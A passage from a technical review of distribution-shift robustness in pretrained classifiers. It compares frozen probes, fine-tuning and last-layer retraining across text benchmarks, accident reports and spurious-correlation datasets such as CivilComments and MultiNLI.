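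They then changed the probing stage to make the probe rely less on easy features. In one version, they trained the probe to give the same answer when they shifted an embedding slightly in the direction that changed the answer most. Fine-tuning from this probe raised OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0%, while CKA stayed at about 0.78, almost the same as for ordinary LP-FT. The backbone had changed about as much in both cases, so the improvement must have come from what the classifier learned to use.

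## Text benchmarks: pretrained or not, frozen or fine-tuned

The experiments behind the distortion theory mostly used images. In the one text experiment described so far, on sentiment in reviews, the probe performed worst. Text benchmarks cover more tasks and kinds of shift, but few measure the effects of both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the evidence on the two comes largely from different studies.

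### Pretrained transformers and the models before them

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen models on seven datasets. They created shifts by splitting a dataset by its metadata or by pairing two datasets for the same task. For example, they trained a sentiment classifier on reviews of American restaurants and tested it on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones. They trained another on short reviews by film critics (SST-2) and tested it on long amateur reviews from IMDb. The other tasks were predicting star ratings on Amazon, rating how similar two sentences are, answering questions about news stories and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

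The older models included a bag-of-words model and several networks built on word2vec or GloVe, which are tables with one fixed vector per word. Some of these networks averaged the vectors, while others passed them through a convolutional network (which detects patterns in short runs of words) or an LSTM (which processes the words in order and keeps a running memory). The pretrained transformers were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa and two compact relatives of BERT.

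The table shows some of the results. The sentiment scores are accuracies, and the similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The LSTM and the convolutional network use word2vec.

| Training → test data | Bag of words | LSTM | Convolutional | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: SST-2 → SST-2 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 73.9 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 92.8 |
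| IMDb → IMDb | 85.9 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 91.0 |
| Similarity: image captions → same | 39.7 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 91.8 | 94.2 |
| Image captions → video captions | 4.4 | 38.3 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| News headlines → same | 26.8 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 87.0 | 91.3 |
| News headlines → other news sentences | 10.1 | −1.9 | 9.8 | 69.9 | 75.5 |

Going from image captions to video captions halved the correlation between the LSTM's ratings and human ratings, and left RoBERTa's unchanged. Going from headlines to other news sentences lowered RoBERTa's correlation by 16 points and left the LSTM's ratings uncorrelated with the human ones.

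Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned all the transformers in the standard way, so their results are evidence for pretraining but not for freezing. Fine-tuning may have made the transformers less robust, but they still beat every older model in every row of the table.

The results don't isolate pretraining either. The transformers differ from the LSTMs in architecture, and no transformer in the study started from random weights. The older networks also had some pretraining, since their word2vec and GloVe vectors were trained on unlabelled text. GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, so the amount of text can't explain BERT's advantage. A more likely reason is that BERT represents words in context, while GloVe gives each word the same vector everywhere.

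Some shifts were too mild to separate the models. When both were trained on American restaurants and tested on the other three cuisines, the convolutional network lost 0.5 points on average and RoBERTa lost 1.0. RoBERTa still scored higher on those cuisines, with 92.0% against 89.1%, but it had also scored higher on American restaurants.

### Size, distillation and the difficulty of the test

Larger models were not reliably more robust. BERT Large lost 5.3 points from SST-2 to IMDb, and BERT Base lost 4.4. On the shift from headlines to other news sentences, BERT Large lost 24.7 points and ended up below BERT Base. A RoBERTa model as large as BERT Large lost less on both shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's larger and more diverse pretraining data, which is a main difference between the two models but not the only one.

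They also report that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. For example, DistilBERT trained on CNN news stories correctly answered 45.0% of questions about CNN stories and 34.8% of questions about Daily Mail stories. This was a drop of 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base.

However, the Daily Mail questions were harder for nearly every model. Even when DistilBERT was trained on the Daily Mail, it answered only 36.7% of them correctly. Training on a different news source therefore lowered its score by 1.9 points, and the other 8.3 points of its drop came from the difficulty of the test. By the same calculation, the loss from training on the other source was 1.5 points for BERT Base and 1.1 for the older question-answering model in the study. On this task, neither distillation nor pretraining made much difference to how well a model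 transferred.

The results of the same calculation for film reviews are mixed. On the IMDb test set, training on SST-2 instead of IMDb lowers the accuracy of the bag-of-words model by 12.0 points and of RoBERTa by 1.5. On the SST-2 test set, training on IMDb instead of SST-2 lowers the accuracy of the convolutional network by 2.3 points and of RoBERTa by 4.6. RoBERTa is still the most accurate model on both test sets. The usual measure of robustness, the drop in accuracy from one test set to another, mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the second set.

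### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, took ten of the same models and corrupted their training data. They reversed a share of the labels in SST-2 and IMDb, left the test labels correct, and concluded that pretrained transformers are less robust to such noise than LSTMs or simple averages of word vectors. These are some of their detailed results:

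| Model | No labels reversed (%) | 30% reversed (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.9 | 88.7 | 6.2 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 | 5.7 |
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 | 11.0 |
| LSTM on word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 | 0.2 |
| Bag of words | 85.6 | 64.7 | 20.9 |

The two large transformers remained the most accurate models at 30% noise, though they lost more accuracy than the LSTM. The ranking depends on the measure, which divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy. A model whose accuracy hardly changes therefore gets a very high score, even if it was never very accurate, which is why averaged word2vec vectors came first.

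The summary by model type also overstates the transformers' loss because it compares different models. According to the detailed results, its 94.25% accuracy without noise is the average of the two large transformers, while its 80.39% with 30% noise is for BERT Base alone. Averaged over all three transformers, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.7%, a loss of 7.6 points instead of 13.9.

Mishra and colleagues then tried to use RoBERTa's embeddings to find the reversed labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, trained many linear classifiers on the embeddings of random subsets of the rest, and counted how often the classifiers agreed with each example's label. The classifiers should rarely predict the reversed labels, but these labels were spread almost evenly over easy and hard examples. With two labels, this can only happen if the classifiers were close to guessing, because a good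 classifier would disagree with most of the wrong labels. The failure was therefore probably due to how the filter was set up rather than to pretrained embeddings in general.

Label noise is also a different problem from distribution shift. The training and test inputs in this experiment came from the same source, so its results do not contradict those of Hendrycks and colleagues on new kinds of text.

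### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ID data usually do better on OOD data too, so a higher OOD score may only mean that a model is better at the task in general. Comparing models with similar ID accuracy is fairer. After training on IMDb, BERT Base and an LSTM built on GloVe got 91.8% and 91.3% right on IMDb, but 87.6% and 79.9% on SST-2. BERT's lead grew from half a point to almost eight, which its ID accuracy would not have predicted.

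Effective robustness, a measure proposed by Taori and colleagues in 2020, makes this comparison for any model. Researchers first plot the ID and OOD accuracies of many ordinary models. The points usually lie close to a straight line once each accuracy a is replaced by its logit, log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The line gives the OOD accuracy β(x) that one would expect from a model with ID accuracy x. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, write the effective robustness of a model f as

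ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

As an invented example, suppose that the OOD value on this scale is always 1 below the ID value. A model with 90% ID accuracy should then get about 77% OOD, and one with 80% should get about 60%. A fine-tuned model that scores 90% ID and 77% OOD has zero effective robustness. A frozen model that scores 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 points, but its OOD accuracy is still 9 points lower than the fine-tuned model's. A developer who only cares about accuracy on the new data should choose the fine-tuned model. Effective robustness is more useful for finding methods that break the usual relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, which might later be combined with better ID accuracy.

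### Question answering: 350 models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this measure to more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The 15 OOD datasets included questions about Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, medical articles, film plots and school textbooks. All scores were F1 scores.

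The models differed in how they were adapted to the task. Some received only the passage and the question (zero-shot use). Others also received a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning), which does not change the model's weights. The rest were trained by gradient descent. Some of these had a new head that marks where the answer starts and ends, and others were tuned to write the answer with their existing output layer.

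Zero-shot and in-context use had clearly higher effective robustness than gradient training. Models tuned on a few examples through the existing output layer fell in between, while models tuned on equally few examples with a new head followed the same line as fully fine-tuned ones. This fits the theory that a head which already matches the backbone protects its features. As the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, GPT models tuned through the output layer became more accurate on SQuAD, but their effective robustness fell.

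Awadalla and colleagues found that freezing most of the backbone made models neither noticeably more nor less robust than training all the weights. They tested LoRA, prefix tuning (which trains only some extra vectors that the model reads before the text) and two kinds of adapter (small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model). Two training methods designed to improve robustness also made no noticeable difference. Neither did the type of transformer or, among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, model size.

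A zero-shot model's scores on SQuAD and on the other datasets should be closer together than those of a model trained on SQuAD, even if it handles new text no better. Training on SQuAD teaches a model how long the answers tend to be and what the questions ask for, and the model loses this advantage on the other datasets. A zero-shot model hasn't been trained on SQuAD, so it has no such advantage to lose.

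The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD scored more than 10 points higher there than the best in-context model, and in absolute terms the two did about equally well on the OOD datasets. For these two models, fine-tuning's advantage on SQuAD did not come with worse OOD performance.

The averages also hide differences between datasets. On new Wikipedia questions, all models did about as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which uses quiz questions and search results, only the larger zero-shot and in-context models, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, kept their advantage. On DROP, where the answers require reasoning over a paragraph, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD. All the trained models learned from SQuAD, so a different training set could change the pattern, and most results come from a single training run.

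### Robustness during fine-tuning

Whereas Awadalla and colleagues compared finished models, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose to a peak and then faded. By the end of training, it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are near-copies of the original test sets, but some remained on two sets that differed more from the originals. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness, and larger and more varied pretraining data raised the peak.

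At their peak, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. Pretraining had therefore given them abilities that ordinary ImageNet training does not produce. Further fine-tuning made them more like the ordinary models.

ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising after effective robustness peaked. Effective robustness fell because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. In the terms of Behring's project, fine-tuning did consume something the backbone had supplied, but the classifier was more accurate on unfamiliar images at the end than at the peak, so the fall in effective robustness doesn't mean training should stop at the peak.

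Effective robustness faded in much the same way whether Andreassen and colleagues trained the whole network or froze the backbone and trained only the last layer. They also plotted published results for CLIP, which had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when used zero-shot but none with a linear probe trained on ImageNet. The backbone was identical in both cases, so the loss must have come from fitting a head to ImageNet's labels.

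This and the results for LoRA and adapters in question answering suggest that effective robustness depends more on how closely a classifier has been fitted to one dataset than on which of its weights have changed. Feature distortion can't be the whole explanation, because a probe doesn't change the features. But the finding doesn't rule out distortion on larger shifts. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, ImageNetV2 was one of the two sets on which fine-tuning beat the probe, and fine-tuning's large losses were on other sets.

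### Accident reports from other industries

*Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (Yapi, Latouche and colleagues, 2026) tested word counts, a frozen backbone and a fine-tuned one on the same shifts, whereas the question-answering study did not include a bag of words or a linear probe. The classifier takes French reports of accidents at work, cut into short pieces that each state one fact, and labels each fact as part of the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident itself or its consequence. For instance, the use of a machine belongs to the work situation, but a machine described as defective is an unfavourable condition.

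All training used 42,244 pieces from 6,040 construction-industry reports. The test data came from metallurgy, chemicals and plastics, and an industrial cleaning company. The first two sets came from the same national database as the construction reports. The company's reports came from its own system and were much shorter, with about two facts each instead of seven. The team chose all settings using only construction data.

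The backbone was Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a multilingual model that produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each text. The baseline was TF-IDF, a bag of words that gives more weight to rare words. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages recognised in each of the four roles:

| Method | Construction (ID) | Metallurgy | Chemicals and plastics | Cleaning company | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
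| TF-IDF, linear head | 83.9 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Frozen backbone, linear head | 86.3 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, cross-entropy | 91.9 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, triplet loss | 89.3 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 82.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, contrastive loss | 92.1 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, SoftTriple loss | 91.7 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 86.4 |

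The frozen backbone scored 1.2 points below TF-IDF on the cleaning company's reports and more than 3 points above it in the two other industries, for an average gain of 1.9 points. Ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy added another 8.9 points, so by the simple division of credit used earlier, the backbone supplied 18% of the improvement and fine-tuning 82%. These shares depend on the choice of baseline, but the 8.9-point gain from fine-tuning does not, and it is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

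Fine-tuning helped most where the shift was largest. It added 5.6 points over the frozen backbone in construction, about 7 in each of the other two industries and 12.4 on the company's reports. The gains grew partly because a classifier that makes more errors has more to correct. On the logit scale, the improvement carried over in full to the new sources, with fine-tuning multiplying the ratio of balanced accuracy to error by 1.8 on average on both ID and OOD data.

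The last three rows of the table are direct evidence about feature distortion. Their training methods use the labels to move pieces with the same role closer together in the embedding space and those with different roles further apart. The team then froze the tuned backbone and fitted the same kind of linear head as for the original one. Some versions added a projector, a small network that compressed the embedding to 128 numbers. Without the projector, the three methods averaged 82.8%, 83.9% and 85.5% OOD, compared with 76.9% for the original embeddings. The embedding size and type of head were the same, so the gain came from changes in the backbone, which improved the embeddings of reports from industries absent from the training data.

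Fine-tuning more of the backbone also worked better. With cross-entropy, tuning only the last one to three transformer blocks gave OOD averages of 80.0% to 82.2%, while tuning all the blocks gave about 85.8%. But full fine-tuning with the triplet loss and the projector averaged only 75.7%, below the frozen backbone and barely above TF-IDF.

These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Over ten repetitions, fine-tuning with cross-entropy averaged 85.7% on OOD data, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Results on the company's reports varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The three best methods are too close to rank.

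The same two experts labelled all four collections by the same written rules, and they agreed on 89% to 94% of the pieces before settling their disagreements. Differing label definitions therefore can't explain the results either. Tests that combine datasets from different research groups often lack this safeguard against concept shift.

Several features of the study favoured fine-tuning. The training set was large, and the frozen backbone was a fairly small model that gave the head one vector per text, without prompts or intermediate layers. The labels also concern a fact's role rather than its subject. An embedding model probably places two sentences about ladders close together, even if one describes the work and the other the fall. Fine-tuning can rearrange the space by role, which is as useful in a steelworks as on a building site. More flexible heads on the frozen embeddings did not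 make up for this. A random forest averaged only 58.2% on OOD data, and XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, averaged 68.3%.

### What a plain probe costs on familiar data

A probe that is less accurate on ID data has to lose less under a shift just to draw level. The size of this handicap varies between tasks. The results given earlier from *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* were for RoBERTa-large with 8,192 labelled training examples, the last row here:

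| Labelled examples | SST-2: plain probe | SST-2: prompted probe | SST-2: fine-tuned | AG News: plain probe | AG News: prompted probe | AG News: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| 512 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| 2,048 | 86.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| 8,192 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.9 |

On sentiment, the plain probe was 16 points behind fine-tuning with 64 labels and still 6 points behind with 8,192. On news topics it was never more than about 4 points behind. One might expect fine-tuning to suffer most when labels are scarce, since it has far more weights to fit, but here the probe suffered more. (Every method could also use a separate set of 1,024 labelled examples to choose its settings, which makes the smallest budgets less small than they look.)

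The prompted probe adds a phrase with a blank to the text, such as "It was ___" after a review, and reads the backbone's vector at the blank. This closed most of the difference on SST-2 but had no consistent effect on AG News. The prompt probably makes the backbone represent the opinion the head needs, while a plain embedding already represents topic well. The accident reports fit this explanation, because their labels depend on a fact's role rather than its topic. A plain probe is therefore a poor test of a frozen backbone's task knowledge when the labels depend on something other than topic.

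The methods ranked in the same order across more tasks. On six datasets that the developers had not used to design their method, the plain probe averaged 63.0% with 512 labels, the prompted probe 68.8% and full fine-tuning 70.2%. LoRA averaged 69.6%.

### Sentiment classifiers on other people's reviews

The developers' own method also keeps the backbone frozen, but it reads many layers through many prompts and chooses among more than a hundred candidate heads. They tested an earlier version of it on reviews from other sources:

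| Training data | Labelled examples | Frozen, many prompts | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 512 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 86.8 |
| SST-2 | 2,048 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| SST-2 | 8,192 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 89.4 |
| Average of six sentiment datasets | 512 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 90.1 |

Across six training datasets, full fine-tuning and LoRA transferred slightly better than a frozen backbone, although the results for SST-2 with 512 labels alone would suggest the opposite. The paper does not claim that freezing improves robustness. The apparent fragility of prompt-based fine-tuning, which would have contradicted the question-answering results, came from two training sets built from the same collection of film reviews. Both the frozen backbone's advantage and the deficit of prompt-based fine-tuning depended on the choice of training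 data, which is a problem for any comparison that starts from a single dataset.

The choice of head affected accuracy more than the choice between freezing and tuning. In early versions of the method, the developers selected heads by their accuracy on one held-out set from the same source as the training data. With 8,192 examples from SST-2, the resulting classifiers were 82.1% accurate on IMDb and Yelp. The developers then added five-fold cross-validation on the training data as a second check. Accuracy on IMDb and Yelp rose to 92.5%, while accuracy on in-distribution data hardly changed. Both versions used the same frozen backbone, so the improvement came from the head.

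## Retraining only the last layer when a shortcut is present

The sentiment classifiers that gained ten points on IMDb and Yelp did so with a new head on an unchanged backbone. Replacing the head can also locate the fault in a fine-tuned classifier that has learned a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do this with a procedure they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). They fine-tune a whole network on data with a known shortcut, discard the head, freeze the backbone, and fit a new linear head to a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

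They build that set by dividing the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and taking the same number from each. They then compare worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, before and after the swap.

### Two comments and two heads

CivilComments, the dataset behind Koh and colleagues' toxicity task, has a shortcut of this kind. Its training comments fall into four groups:

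| | Not toxic | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity group mentioned | 148,186 | 12,731 | 7.9% |
| Identity group mentioned | 90,337 | 17,784 | 16.4% |

A comment that mentions men, women, LGBT people, a race or a religion is about twice as likely to be toxic as one that doesn't, but there are exceptions. A harmless comment that begins "I think you may have misunderstood what 'straw men' are" counts as mentioning men, while the toxic comment "Hahahaha putting his faith in Snopes. Pathetic." mentions none of these groups.

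Suppose that the embedding holds just two numbers, h for hostility and m for a mention, and that a positive score means toxic. The values here are invented:

| Comment | h | m | Old head: 3h + 2m − 2 | New head: 5h − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw men (harmless) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6, toxic | −1.0, not toxic |
| Snopes (toxic) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2, not toxic | 1.0, toxic |

Ordinary training gives m a positive weight because this reduces the average error. In a balanced set, half of the comments with a mention are toxic, as are half of those without, so a weight on m no longer helps.

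The new head works here because the backbone represents h and m separately. If the embedding held only their sum, its value would be 1.2 for the harmless comment and 0.6 for the toxic one, and any head that treats higher values as more toxic would rank the harmless comment as more toxic.

### Worst-group accuracy before and after

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments and on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is negation. Of the training pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never", 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. In one pair that has such a word but is not a contradiction, the first sentence says that a lawyer did not know something, and the second reads "he realised that the lawyer had no idea".

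The team took the examples for the new head from the validation data. The smallest of the six MultiNLI groups there has 613 pairs, so a balanced set has 3,678 pairs, compared with 206,175 in the training data. They fitted a head to each of ten balanced sets, sampling the larger groups at random, and averaged the heads' weights. For CivilComments they used 16 overlapping groups, one of toxic and one of non-toxic comments for each of eight identities.

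They also tried taking the balanced set from the training data, and training the backbone with the minority groups removed. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, in per cent:

| Backbone trained on | Head fitted to | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | The same data | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| All training data | Balanced training examples | 71.5 / 82.5 | 58.0 / 92.0 |
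| All training data | Balanced new examples | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| No minority groups | The same data | 66.0 / 82.5 | 8.4 / 73.8 |
| No minority groups | Balanced training examples | 73.0 / 82.2 | 66.5 / 85.9 |

A linear head can't add information to an embedding. If a new head improves accuracy on the worst group, the embedding must already have contained the useful features, and the old head must have weighted them badly. The clearest case is the backbone trained on CivilComments without minority groups. All its toxic training comments mentioned an identity and none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier could fit the data using the mention alone. Worst-group accuracy was 8.4% with the original head and 66.5% with a new head on the same backbone.

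The new head should be trained on examples that the backbone hasn't seen. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that the backbone has already fitted the minority examples in its training data, so their embeddings differ from those of new minority examples. This would also explain why worst-group accuracy is higher in the last row than in the second. Both balanced sets came from the training data, but the backbone in the last row had never seen the minority groups.

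Part of the improvement on CivilComments may have little to do with identities. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, and balancing the groups raises this to about half, so the new head labels comments as toxic more readily. That would explain the loss of almost five points in average accuracy. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used a simpler version of the dataset with the four groups shown above. A new head raised worst-group accuracy from 61.0% to 78.8%. Training the whole network with equal weight on the two labels reached 78.9% when they stopped training at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data, but 63.4% without early stopping.

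MultiNLI is a cleaner test because its three labels are about equally common. Retraining the last layer narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 16.9 points to 7.4, so the original last layer accounted for a little over half of the gap. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the worst group's examples are harder.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether training designed to resist shortcuts produces better features. Group DRO, a leading method of this kind, trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups that currently have the highest loss. With new heads, its backbones reached 71.8% or 73.3% on MultiNLI, depending on when training stopped, and the ordinarily trained backbone reached 72.6%. Group DRO's large advantage on images also mostly disappeared once every backbone had a new head. Its benefit therefore came mainly from a better head, which supports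 attributing much of the failure to the head.

### What the backbone knew before the task

None of this shows where the useful features came from. BERT may have had them after pretraining, in which case fine-tuning only added a bad head, or it may have learned them during fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by fitting balanced heads to MultiNLI embeddings from before and after fine-tuning. One head predicted the relation between the sentences (the core feature) and another predicted whether the second sentence contained a negation (the shortcut). The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, measure how easily a linear head can decode each feature:

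| Feature | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, before fine-tuning | 37.4 | 34.4 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Relation, after fine-tuning | 73.8 | 76.6 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Negation, before fine-tuning | 69.9 | 57.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 |
| Negation, after fine-tuning | 83.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 |

Random guessing would get 33% for the relation and 50% for the negation. Before fine-tuning, the BERT models scored barely above chance on their worst group for the relation, and fine-tuning roughly doubled those scores. It also made the negation easier to decode, but by less in every model. In DeBERTa, a newer family of pretrained models, fine-tuning raised the relation score by more than 20 points and the negation score by no more than three.

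The results on the worst group, where the shortcut fails, count against leaving the backbone untouched. The fine-tuned BERT-Base got 66.1% of that group right even with the head from ordinary training, which relied on the shortcut. The frozen version got 37.4% with a balanced head. For DeBERTa-Large, the figures were 81.2% and 61.8%. The frozen backbones might have done better with a prompt, which helped plain probes on sentiment, but Izmailov and colleagues did not test this.

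Pretraining was also necessary. A BERT-Base network trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached 45.4% with a balanced head. Pretraining without fine-tuning gave 37.4%, and pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave 73.8%. Pretraining therefore added 28 points to a fine-tuned network, and fine-tuning added 36 to a pretrained one, but summing these gains would count some of the improvement twice. The network without pretraining encoded the shortcut best, scoring 94.9% for negation.

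A better pretrained model helped more than a new head. With ordinary heads, replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 81.2%, whereas giving BERT-Base a new head raised it to 73.8%. The DeBERTa models also gained less from a new head than BERT-Base did, improving by 1.9 and 3.6 points.

Results on images were mixed. Waterbirds contains pictures of land and water birds whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. On this dataset, one large pretrained network reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst group with a frozen backbone and 94.3% after fine-tuning. Its pretraining data had included many of the bird species as labelled classes, so there was little left to learn. Fine-tuning helped on the other image datasets, and on one about celebrities' hair colour it often made the shortcut harder to decode.

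The MultiNLI result doesn't rule out feature distortion, because the test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs and only the proportions of the groups differed. Fine-tuning could improve the features for all six groups and still make them worse for some other kind of text.

### Shortcuts that survive the new head

A higher worst-group accuracy doesn't mean that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, raise this objection on the basis of skin images. The task is to tell cancerous from harmless lesions. Nearly half of the harmless images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the cancerous ones do. To get a balanced set, the team pasted patches into some cancerous images. It had 60 validation images per group, and these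 were the results on the test images:

| Group | Old head (%) | New head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Harmless, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Cancerous, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Cancerous, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report an improvement from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst under the old head. A different group is worst under the new head, so the improvement by the usual definition is smaller, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

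They then looked at which parts of the image activated individual neurons in the embedding. The new head had set 96% of its weights to zero and so ignored many neurons that responded only to patches. Some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A head can't use such a neuron to detect the lesion without also being influenced by the patch.

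A linear head can still separate the features in some mixed neurons. If one neuron carries h + m and another carries m, the head can subtract the second from the first to recover h. Le and colleagues describe neurons that switch from one feature to the other, and subtraction doesn't work so simply for those. They caution that the activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. They leave open whether the fault lies in logistic regression, for failing to pick the right neurons, or in the backbone.

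The accuracies in the table are also hard to interpret. The pasted patches made no difference to the old head, which suggests it didn't treat them like real ones. The new head was much more accurate on images with patches in both classes. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut that the balancing created.

Kirichenko and colleagues' measurements support a weaker form of the objection. They tested classifiers on photographs of objects placed on random backgrounds. With a head fitted to ordinary photographs, the prediction matched the background instead of the object in 14.8% of cases. Refitting the head on randomly mixed backgrounds lowered this to 11.2%, which reduced the dependence on backgrounds but did not remove it. Izmailov and colleagues concede that the procedure may not find the best linear head for a given backbone, so its results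 are better read as a lower limit on what the features allow than as proof that the shortcut has gone.

### Heads without balanced labels

In practice, the data used to fit the new head limits how well it performs. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that refitting helps even when the new examples have the same imbalance as the training data. They first hypothesized that fine-tuning makes the embeddings of training examples within each class nearly identical, which would bias the old head, while the embeddings of new examples stay spread out. They did not find this effect within the usual length of training.

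The explanation was group balance. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the refit. Refitting helped substantially only when the refit data were better balanced than the original training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. At MultiNLI's natural group proportions, ordinary training outperformed every version of the refit.

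They also found that a refitted head reached about the same worst-group accuracy as full training on data with the same balance, with the closest match on CivilComments. Refitting is therefore a way to use a small balanced set with little compute, but it is no better at removing shortcuts than full training on such data. Refitting also requires knowing what the shortcut is and finding enough examples where it fails. A program can search for negation words, but the smallest MultiNLI group still had only 613 pairs in a validation set of more than 82,000. Mentions of an identity are harder to label, and a developer who faces an unknown shift may not know which feature to look for.

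The evidence on text also comes from small models. Hill and colleagues used BERT-Base, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. DeBERTa-Large, the strongest text model in these experiments, is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. Its results suggest that the head matters less as the backbone improves, but four models on one dataset are limited evidence from which to extrapolate.

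A head fitted only to ID data can pick up a shortcut even if the backbone has never seen the task. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why. Linear probes usually include a penalty on large weights. A feature that varies a lot across the embeddings needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score, so using it costs little. If direction j of the embedding has variance λⱼ and contributes vⱼ to the score (measured for a one-standard-deviation change), the penalty is

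τ Σⱼ vⱼ² / λⱼ,

where τ sets its strength. If mentions of an identity have a variance of 25 and hostility a variance of 1, the same contribution to the score costs 25 times less for mentions. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because gradient descent has the same preference when the head can fit the training data perfectly.

Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the embeddings before fitting the head, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Whitening requires no group labels. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature, and the remaining dimensions were noise. As the number of noise dimensions grew, the ordinary head classified most examples by the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, so it failed on test data where the shortcut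 was random. After whitening, the head was almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and it remained much more accurate than the ordinary head beyond that point. They also report improvements on standard benchmarks, including when they combined whitening with DFR. Whitening can magnify directions that contain mostly noise, so they adjust the estimated variances first.

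## Measurements of the representations themselves

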